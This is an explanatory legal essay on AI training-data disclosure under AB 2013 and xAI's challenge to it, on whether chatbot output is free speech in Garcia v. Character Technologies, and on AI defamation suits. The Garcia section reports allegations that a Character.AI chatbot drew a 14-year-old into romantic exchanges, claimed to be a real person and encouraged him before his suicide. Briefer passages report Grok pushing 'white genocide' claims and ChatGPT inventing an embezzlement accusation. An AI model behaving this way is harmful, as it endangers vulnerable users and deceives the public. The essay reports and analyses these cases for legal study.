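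EU law gives press publishers no claim over individual words or "very short extracts", and a court could read that phrase broadly because free expression includes readers' right to receive news. Anyone may also repeat facts, so a summary in new words is easier to defend than a passage copied from the article. But if training counts as reproduction and falls outside the text and data mining exception, Google cannot rely on free expression to justify the copying.

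A developer could then only challenge the legislation itself, by arguing that a copyright directive with no wider exception for training violates the EU Charter's guarantee of free expression. Poland brought a similar challenge against another part of the 2019 directive, which in practice requires large platforms to filter user uploads. It lost in 2022 because the court found that the directive had enough safeguards for lawful uploads. A developer would have to explain why the training rule restricts expression more than an upload filter does, even though it allows training on any work whose owner has not opted out.

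## California's training-data disclosure law

AB 2013, a California law passed in 2024, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. People need to know that a developer trained on their posts or books before they can object to it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has sued to block the law, arguing that the First Amendment protects its right not to say how it trains its models. The case is about compelled speech, whereas the earlier disputes in the United States were about restrictions on what a company could do with information.

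A federal trial judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and it remains in force. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and none appears to have followed by early December.

### What developers must publish

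AB 2013 applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California, even for free, or who substantially modifies one, for example by retraining it. It took effect on 1 January 2026 but reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a law professor's blog post, reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

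1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which the developer may give as a range
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
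8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection is continuing
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

A developer could answer most of these from its records. The second and ninth also require it to explain its purposes, and xAI has concentrated on those two in its appeal.

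These topics are a minimum, because the statute says the summary is not limited to them. But the statute does not expressly require a list of individual works. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on her drawings might learn the name of a source and the dates of collection, but would then have to investigate further.

The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies or for developers who release their model weights.

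The statute itself sets no penalty. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has requested money from that law's fund for enforcement. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary must be. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data.

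### xAI's complaint

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary of its own the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It feared that the state would demand more. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would suspend the law while the case was pending.

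California argued that xAI lacked standing, meaning a real stake that would entitle it to sue. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because xAI had complied only in part and plainly did not want to disclose more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company.

Two of xAI's three claims concern property and vagueness rather than expression. One relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and Bernal accepted that details of a dataset might be trade secrets, but xAI had written about AI companies in general without saying what was unusual about its own data. The other claim is that the law is too vague because it does not define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI had used the word throughout its complaint without difficulty. Neither ruling is final, and xAI could return with better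 evidence. Sokhansanj thinks the property claim is helped by the law reaching back to 2022, because developers who built models then could not have known that they would have to disclose anything. But it is hard for xAI to argue that compliance destroys trade secrets when its competitors have complied.

### Three tests for compelled disclosure

The First Amendment includes a right not to speak, which covers facts as well as opinions. Courts therefore apply strict scrutiny to a disclosure law by default, unless the disclosure is commercial speech.

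| Test | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech in general | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Some compelled commercial speech | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

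*Central Hudson* (1980) was about New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. Its test protects only advertising that concerns a lawful activity and isn't misleading, and the government may ban the rest. *Zauderer* (1985) was about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The state required such advertisements to mention that losing clients might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out.

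Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, so it matters a good deal when courts apply it. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three views among judges. Some apply *Zauderer* to compelled commercial speech generally and *Central Hudson* to restrictions. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception and apply *Central Hudson* when a disclosure doesn't qualify. A minority would confine *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements, which would make it almost useless for defending AI disclosure laws.

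### How courts narrowed the lenient test

Until 2018 courts usually reviewed laws requiring businesses to disclose facts under *Zauderer*. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* that year, the Supreme Court considered a California law about crisis pregnancy centres, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. Licensed centres had to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

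Lower courts have disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges said the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy, even though people argue about whether phone radiation is harmful. Later Ninth Circuit panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

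Two Ninth Circuit decisions in 2024 went further by holding that certain reports were not commercial speech, so neither *Zauderer* nor *Central Hudson* could apply. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges thought that a state might require a platform to publish its existing terms of service, but these reports would have revealed the company's views on contested political questions. One of the judges' examples, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy, was whether a company considers a post repeating slogans from a campus protest to be hate speech.

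A legislature could try to present a demand for a company's opinions as a demand for facts, because it is a fact that the company holds them. The judges in *X Corp.* anticipated this and said that a company does not turn its beliefs into commercial speech by writing them into a moderation policy.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law on children's privacy and safety that required online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children and what they would do about them. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. Deciding which content is harmful is a judgement about other people's speech, even when it has little to do with party politics.

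Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more comfortable with disclosures to customers about how a product works than with those suggesting it is harmful. They acknowledge that this isn't a formal rule, and cigarette warnings are an obvious exception.

### How Judge Bernal decided

Bernal first considered who receives the information. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose it directly to the public rather than report it to an agency, as some other laws require. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that under a recent Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), courts generally apply strict scrutiny to direct public disclosures unless they are commercial speech.

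Bernal then found that the summaries probably were commercial speech. Judges usually ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Only the second is clearly true of a training-data summary. But the judges in *Stolfi* had treated those questions as a poor guide to compelled disclosures, since nobody makes such disclosures voluntarily. They upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to explain their prices, because the explanations gave people information about actual or possible purchases. Bernal thought AB 2013 did the same for people choosing between AI models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, someone might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

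xAI said that California's real aim was to root out data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so to influence what models say. Bernal answered that the phrase came from a trade union federation that supported the bill. Nothing in the statute required developers to report on bias or change their models' outputs.

The judge was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and a website summary of training data was even further from that setting. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, which made California's task harder.

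Under that test, the judge said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He was less sure whether California had required more than it needed to. Evidence might show that high-level summaries were of little use for important decisions, or that a narrower law would inform consumers just as well. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which fell short of the likelihood required for an injunction.

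The ruling is cautious and based on a limited record. To get the ruling it wanted, xAI had to show that it would probably win, whereas at trial California would have to justify the law. Bernal's remark about a "distinct possibility" therefore means that California could still lose if its evidence is weak, not that he thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

### The case for silence

xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its appeal, according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). It had set out much of its reasoning in March in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which urged the Supreme Court to hear the drug companies' appeal in *Stolfi*.

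xAI first argues that *Zauderer* doesn't apply to a developer that isn't advertising. The Ohio lawyer had chosen to make a claim that could mislead clients, so the state could require him to add the missing information. xAI wants to say nothing about its data, so in its view there is no misleading statement to correct. It adds that the Supreme Court has applied *Central Hudson* only to restrictions on commercial speech, and that a court must apply strict scrutiny if neither test fits.

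xAI's best argument is that the test of usefulness to consumers is circular. The Ninth Circuit accepts that a state cannot compel speech merely to satisfy consumer curiosity, but almost any fact about a product might influence somebody's purchase. On the reasoning in *Stolfi*, that possibility both makes the disclosure commercial speech and supplies the substantial interest that justifies it. xAI says a state could use the test to make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs disclose how many hours its junior bankers work. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeal court judge, raised a similar worry in a 2014 case about meat-origin labels. He thought that if consumers' interest in information were enough, there would be "no end" to what states could demand.

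A summary too general to help competitors may also be too general to help customers choose between two chatbots. OpenAI's summary, which groups the data for all its systems, is an example. If California requires enough detail for customers to compare products, xAI has a stronger claim that it must reveal secrets. The company argues in its reply brief that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what to collect.

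xAI also argues that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. One version of this argument relies on the exemptions, because California lets some developers stay silent and not others. A similar argument helped to defeat Vermont's prescription law in *Sorrell*, but that law was aimed at salespeople's message, whereas AB 2013's exemptions depend on what a system is for. Sokhansanj considers the argument weak for this reason. A developer of aircraft software doesn't have a different opinion from xAI that California is trying to promote.

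The version of the argument based on bias is more serious. xAI regards the choice of training data as an editorial judgement. If the state makes a developer reveal its sources so that critics can complain about them, the developer may change its data to avoid the criticism, which may change its model's outputs. Bernal was right that the quoted phrase came from a supporter of the bill, but it was not the only reference to bias. According to a state senate committee's analysis, transparency would help to "identify and mitigate biases". That evidence still falls well short of showing viewpoint discrimination, because the law requires the same summary from every covered developer, whatever its model's political leaning.

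### The replies

California describes the summaries as factual information that helps people compare AI products. In its appeal brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls this "classic commercial speech". It also says that xAI has never identified a specific secret it would have to publish. California wants the Ninth Circuit to apply the lenient test that Bernal declined to use.

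Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit organisation, and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting the state. LASST (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels. Food companies would often prefer not to mention saturated fat, and drug companies would prefer not to list side effects, but courts have long accepted rules that require these disclosures. On this view, xAI's reluctance to publish the summaries is not an objection to the law, since a state has no need to compel what companies would publish anyway.

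In its Supreme Court brief, xAI likened its training data to Coca-Cola's secret formula. But Coca-Cola lists its ingredients on the can and still keeps the recipe secret. AI developers can likewise comply with AB 2013 without revealing trade secrets, as long as the state accepts summaries roughly as detailed as an ingredient list.

LASST's view of which test applies fits Ninth Circuit precedent better. In the Berkeley phone case, the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* applies even when a state isn't trying to prevent deception. The Supreme Court also referred to *Zauderer* in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) when it discussed disclosure rules for social media companies that were unrelated to misleading advertisements. Bernal's hesitation makes more sense as a prediction about the Supreme Court than as a description of Ninth Circuit law.

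LASST distinguishes *X Corp.* on the ground that developers write their summaries in their own words, may add any explanation they like, and don't have to use the state's categories of objectionable content. It also gives examples of customers who need the information, such as a hospital that may have to check whether a product puts it in breach of health privacy law, or a company worried about copyright liability when it buys an AI tool. These are better examples than the ordinary chatbot user, because a business making a large purchase has a reason to read the summary and ask for more. But a large customer could also ask the developer directly, which makes it less clear that a public summary is necessary.

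LASST says that engineers use "bias" to mean a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will make poor predictions for weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. Reporting either fact doesn't require a political opinion. This argument works for those examples, but a chatbot's treatment of immigration or religion can also be biased in the political sense, and a general training-data summary may be relevant to both kinds of bias.

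The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that xAI has not shown an undue burden on its speech. The institute says that transparency helps people to decide "as both consumers and citizens". The reference to citizens is a little awkward for California, because the more a summary matters to public debate about AI, the easier it is for xAI to describe it as political speech rather than product information.

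Neither brief fully answers xAI's question about where the power to demand information would end. *Zauderer* sets some limits, since a disclosure must be factual and not too burdensome. It would prevent a state from making a carmaker say whether a rival's car is better, another of xAI's examples. It would less obviously protect Rolex, given that *Stolfi* allowed Oregon to demand explanations of drug prices.

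### The appeal

At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer the same question about limits. The state has a harder time answering clearly because the twelve topics in AB 2013 are only a minimum.

The three judges could uphold Bernal's decision on narrow grounds, because xAI produced so little evidence about its own data. They could also decide which legal test applies, which would matter far more than whether xAI gets its injunction. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI would endanger disclosure rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for LASST, expects the judges to lean towards California. The constitutional claims will still need a final decision, whoever wins the appeal. Bernal has paused the case in his court during the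 appeal, so the parties have yet to develop the evidence he said was missing.

Nine days before the hearing, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the state may require large companies to publish the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But the judges held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment: reporting indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers, and publishing reports on the financial risks of climate change.

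The result is encouraging for most of AB 2013, since a developer knows roughly how much data it has and when it collected it, much as a company knows how much electricity it bought. However, a state can't assume that a disclosure is safe because it is quantitative. Indirect emissions are also numbers, but a company usually has to estimate them from other people's activities. A developer would be in a similar position if California required it to name the owner of every web page in its training data.

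*Stolfi* may be overturned. The drug companies have petitioned the Supreme Court, which asked Oregon to respond by 29 May 2026, according to the docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026). LASST still treated the petition as undecided in July. It argues that California would win even without *Stolfi*, because the Berkeley decision and another from 2019 support the same approach.

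### Three questions for a developer

Suppose a state is considering three questions that it could require a chatbot's developer to answer on its website.

The first item in AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where their training data came from. This is a fact about a product, so the disclosure is probably commercial speech. The state should win under *Zauderer*. The developer might argue that the subject is controversial because of the copyright lawsuits, but naming a source doesn't require it to take a side in them, and the Berkeley decision suggests that this is what matters. The state should also win under *Central Hudson* if it accepts broad categories of sources. Requiring every source would be riskier, because the developer could argue that a shorter list would give customers almost as much information. Under strict scrutiny, the state would probably lose even with the shorter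 list, because helping people choose a chatbot is unlikely to count as a compelling interest.

**What steps did you take against bias?** The legal standard would depend on how the state words this question. If it asks whether the developer removed any data and why, it requires roughly what AB 2013 already does, and *Zauderer* could apply. A question about the ages of the patients in a medical dataset would be safer still. But if the state lists political or racial prejudices and asks what the developer did about each, the developer has to say what it regards as prejudice. That is close to *X Corp.*, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. A developer that did nothing would also have to publish an answer that sounds like an admission, even if it believes its data were already balanced. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing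 of a contested issue, and the word "bias" alone may do that. If a court treated the answer as commercial speech but found it too controversial for *Zauderer*, the state would have to satisfy *Central Hudson*. Its argument would be stronger for a diagnostic tool, where unrepresentative data could injure patients, than for a chatbot that writes poems.

**How likely is your model to help someone cause a catastrophe?** The developer can only answer with a forecast, and experts would disagree about it. The answer is therefore not purely factual, and the disputes over acrylamide and glyphosate suggest that it is also controversial, so *Zauderer* is unlikely to apply. Under *NetChoice*, the developer has a good argument that the state is making it express an opinion about risk, which would lead to strict scrutiny. The state's interest is much stronger here than in the other two questions, since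 preventing mass deaths is as compelling as any interest could be. But the state would have difficulty showing that the requirement is narrowly tailored, because a percentage that nobody can check may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Even under *Central Hudson*, it would have to show that publishing the percentage directly advances safety.

The state could instead ask which safety tests the developer ran and what the results were. Those are facts, although the developer might still object if the state made it present a disputed test as a measure of danger. The glyphosate case involved a similar problem, because California's warning relied on one scientific body's classification of the chemical although other agencies disagreed.

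## Chatbot words as speech in Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida declined to say that a chatbot's answers were speech. Those answers look more like speech than anything else an AI developer makes, because people read and reply to them. The case was about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after ten months of conversations with chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

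### The lawsuit

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Users can design their own characters, but the company's model and training data have more influence on what the characters write.

Sewell Setzer III started using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app, spent more time alone and did not understand that the character he loved was not real. His therapist, who did not know about the app, thought social media was causing his problems. He died in February 2024. In his last messages he told the character he would come home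 to her, and the chatbot's replies encouraged him.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out these allegations, which no court tested, in ruling on a motion to dismiss.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included negligence, product defects, failure to warn and deceptive business practices. She sued Google because it had supplied the company's computing power and, she alleged, had known from its own research that the technology was dangerous.

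The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. American courts have long rejected suits that blame a death on a song, a film or a game. In one case the judge cited, a mother blamed her son's suicide on Dungeons & Dragons. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Garcia wanted a court order that would change how the chatbots worked for everyone.

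### What Judge Conway decided

Judge Anne Conway first considered whether the company could rely on its users' rights, since parties to a lawsuit can usually assert only their own. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers, and once let a beer vendor challenge a law against selling beer to young men, although the law discriminated against the customers, not the vendor. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, so it could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. In a footnote citing a 1983 case about a talking cat, she added that the chatbot itself had no rights.

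This helped the company only if the words were speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment covers. Conway replied that she needed to know how chatbots resemble games, not just whether they do. Games are covered because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music. The company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

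Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but she did not rule that chatbot output is not speech, although news reports sometimes describe the decision that way. The company could have raised the defense again with evidence about how its model works. Still, AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result unfortunate. The company had expected the First Amendment to end the case early but instead faced a trial.

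Another part of the order may be as useful to people suing AI companies. Product liability law does not usually treat ideas or words as products, but Conway held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made characters imitate human mannerisms. In testimony to the US Senate that September, Garcia (2025) also criticised chatbot memory that builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

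A court could hold a company responsible for a missing age check even if the chatbot's output is speech, because the check has little to do with what the chatbot writes. The characters' human mannerisms, such as writing "Uhm" and insisting that they were real people, are harder to classify because they consist of words. A judge who considered the output speech would have trouble treating those words as a design defect.

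Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of Garcia's case continue.

### No appeal, then a settlement

In federal court, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss must normally wait until the case ends before appealing. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a disputed question of law if the answer might shorten the case. Character Technologies asked for an early appeal, and several outside groups tried to file briefs on the request.

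FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that early rulings about new technology tend to last. Its example is *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision about Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Hundreds of courts later adopted the decision's reasoning.

Conway refused to consider the outside briefs, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later, she also refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the company won the appeal, and that the appeal court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. The second reason is persuasive because whether a chatbot's output expresses anyone's choices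 depends on how people built it, and nobody had yet produced evidence about that.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other courts need not follow.

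### Does a developer speak through its model?

The company had relied on its users' rights, but some of its supporters thought that a developer has rights of its own. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), starts with ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules for responding to particular words. If someone mentioned their mother, ELIZA asked about other family members. Weizenbaum could not have known everything ELIZA would produce, because it often quoted the user, but the rules reflected his judgements.

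Today's developers make similar choices less directly, through training data, ratings and written specifications of what a model should and should not say. EFF and CDT compare developers to cable companies, which the Supreme Court treats as speakers because they choose which channels to carry, even though they do not control every programme. FIRE compares them to parade organisers. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade were expressing themselves by choosing who could march, so the state could not make them include a group they had rejected.

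In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Peter Salib (2024) thinks these comparisons fail. Parade organisers know roughly what the marchers will say, but Salib points out that developers of general-purpose models want a system that can say almost anything, including things the developers have never considered or would reject. He asks readers to imagine all the possible answers to "What is your favorite number?", nearly all of which the developer would disagree with. In his view, a model's answers are no more its developer's speech than a child's words are her parents'.

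The favourite-number example is a little unfair, because developers do not care which number a model picks. They do work hard to control whether it explains how to make a nerve agent. But Salib is right that most answers fall between these extremes. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) think the First Amendment protects AI output, but even they accept in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that it may be hard to say whether developers have rights in words they could not predict.

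### Justice Barrett and human choice

Conway took her approach to this problem from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wrote separately about how much of that choosing a person must do for it to count as expression.

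Barrett thought that if a platform's owners decide to remove posts that support a particular position, and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out the owners' expressive choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She was also unsure whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when owners use an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to the tool to determine what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this last example.

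FIRE correctly objects that Barrett was writing only for herself and asked a question without answering it, so *Moody* did not require Conway's conclusion. Her question also fits the claim poorly, because she was asking whether a platform is speaking, whereas Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive words. The developer's choices matter much less to that right.

For claims by developers, though, Barrett's question is a good one, and the answer depends on how the developer shaped the output.

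**System instructions** are text that a developer or business gives a model before a conversation starts. If a newspaper instructs its chatbot not to endorse candidates, the chatbot's refusals carry out the newspaper's decision, much like the algorithm that removes posts supporting one position. EFF and CDT give the example of Elon Musk's chatbot, which brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because programmers had told it to emphasise them. An instruction to be cheerful and friendly also reflects a choice, but the model supplies nearly all the content.

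**Fine-tuning** is further training that adjusts how a model answers. A company might fine-tune a model by telling raters to prefer answers that criticise abortion. The model's later criticism would then express the company's view, even though nobody at the company wrote it. If the company instead rewards answers that keep people talking, the model is closer to Barrett's example of a feed that shows users what they like. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies used her son's data to hold his attention. Proving this would have weakened any claim that the conversations expressed the company's views.

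Users choose their prompts and sometimes the message of the output, as when someone asks for a poem attacking the mayor. Someone who asks which two medicines are dangerous together has not chosen the answer, because they don't know it.

A court that took this test seriously would need evidence about the particular model, and perhaps the particular answer, so it could not decide once and for all whether chatbot output is speech. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, suggests that a judge might ask, for example, how much of the training data came from people, whether the system operates without human instructions, and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. He thinks today's chatbots still have a sufficient human link.

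AI agents will make it harder to decide whose speech, if anyone's, an AI system's output is. *Of Slop and Swarms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hypothetical inventor who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks the targets, writes and posts thousands of attacks, and keeps whichever versions spread best. A state then bans autonomous AI electioneering. The inventor wrote none of the attacks, but he chose their point of view, which is what Barrett asked about. He might therefore have a stronger free speech claim than the developer of an ordinary chatbot that has written nothing political, which would be an unwelcome result for a legislature worried about elections.

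### The rights of users

Volokh and his co-authors think courts may be able to avoid the question of developers' rights, because users have rights too. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects people who receive information as well as those who provide it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign governments that sent the propaganda did not need First Amendment rights for the Americans to win.

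*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that hearing something does not make it speech. For example, a falling tree does not speak, even if someone hears it. On this view, a language model, unlike foreign propagandists, does not intend to say anything.

The comparison to a tree is weaker than it looks. A government that banned rain gauges to hide a drought would restrict what people can learn, even though rain is not speech. Jane Bambauer's argument about data, which Clearview's supporters used in Illinois, leads to the same conclusion.

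The objection does show how far the listener theory could extend. Nearly every product conveys information, and if courts protected all of it, they would have to review even rules about fuel gauges as limits on speech. Courts could use Bambauer's test to exclude from that review rules aimed only at product safety.

Users can also claim to be speakers. EFF and CDT mention people who use chatbots to draft sermons, wedding vows and polite complaints to a neighbour. FIRE adds that a 2024 ruling against California's restrictions on election deepfakes treated AI output as protected speech. The ruling is less helpful for chatbot companies than FIRE suggests, because people had made those videos to publish them and had adopted the output as their own.

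Salib replies that people usually ask a chatbot a question because they want something they had not thought of. If a friend answers your question, you have not spoken the friend's words. This seems right for factual questions, but less so for stories. Someone who invents a character, writes half the dialogue and steers the plot is a co-author of the result. FIRE compares Sewell's conversations to interactive fan fiction, which describes what appeared on his screen fairly accurately. The comparison also shows why the theory is difficult to use as a defence in *Garcia*, where the company was relying on its users' rights against the family of a user who had died.

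### Could the words be nobody's speech?

If neither developers nor users are speaking, and the model has no rights, the output may be nobody's protected speech. The legal website Lawfare describes several ways to reach this conclusion. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that speakers must know what they are saying as they say it, and nobody knows what a model will produce. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models do not intend to communicate. The early chatbot ELIZA is a problem for Austin and Levy's argument, because its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, did not know exactly what it would say either, but many people would still call its responses his work.

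Salib's version is the most developed and starts from safety. He expects future models to be able to help people design viruses or attack power grids. In his view, effective laws will have to limit model outputs well before a catastrophe occurs. If those outputs are protected speech, courts will apply strict scrutiny to these laws. He thinks some narrow laws might survive, but those most likely to prevent disasters would have difficulty doing so.

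However, the need for a law does not determine whether it restricts speech. Governments have urgent reasons to punish incitement to riot, but incitement still consists of words. Salib's conclusion therefore has to rest on his arguments that do not depend on safety, including those about developers and users. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues partly from consequences but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he worries more about a government that can decide which answers an AI may give.

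In a hypothetical example from FIRE, a student asks a chatbot about race in the American military after the government has ordered AI companies to leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, a group of Black pilots who fought in the Second World War. If the chatbot's answers are not speech at all, the First Amendment does not seem to forbid the order.

Salib's answer is that the First Amendment also gives some protection to listening and to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers, and he would place AI outputs in these categories. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny or something more lenient, and the student could challenge the order as a restriction on what she may read. Salib and his critics therefore disagree less than the title of his article suggests, and mostly about how strong the government's reasons need to be. His more lenient tests would make it easier for the government to defend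 a ban on instructions for making a virus, but they seem too weak for an order that erases part of history, unless judges add a rule against viewpoint discrimination. Whether model weights are speech, as some courts have held of computer code, is a separate issue.

### Defamation suits against AI companies

FIRE also noted that if a chatbot's output isn't speech, it is hard to see how it can defame anyone, because defamation requires a false statement of fact. Yet people have sued AI companies for defamation, and judges have heard the cases.

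In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun rights group's lawsuit. The answer included a false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025, two days before Conway issued her order in Florida. The Georgia judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist soon established that the claim was false. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm.

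The judge treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court created this rule to protect speakers who criticise powerful people. OpenAI benefited from it although nobody had established that ChatGPT's answer was OpenAI's speech. Under Conway's approach, a judge might first ask whether anyone at OpenAI had chosen to say anything about Walters, and presumably no one had.

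The two decisions do not formally conflict, since a company can be responsible for false words it did not choose. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, would let courts apply defamation law to AI companies while still treating most output as protected, as they do with publishers. That approach would at least be consistent, because a company that wants a publisher's protections should not be able to deny that it published the output.

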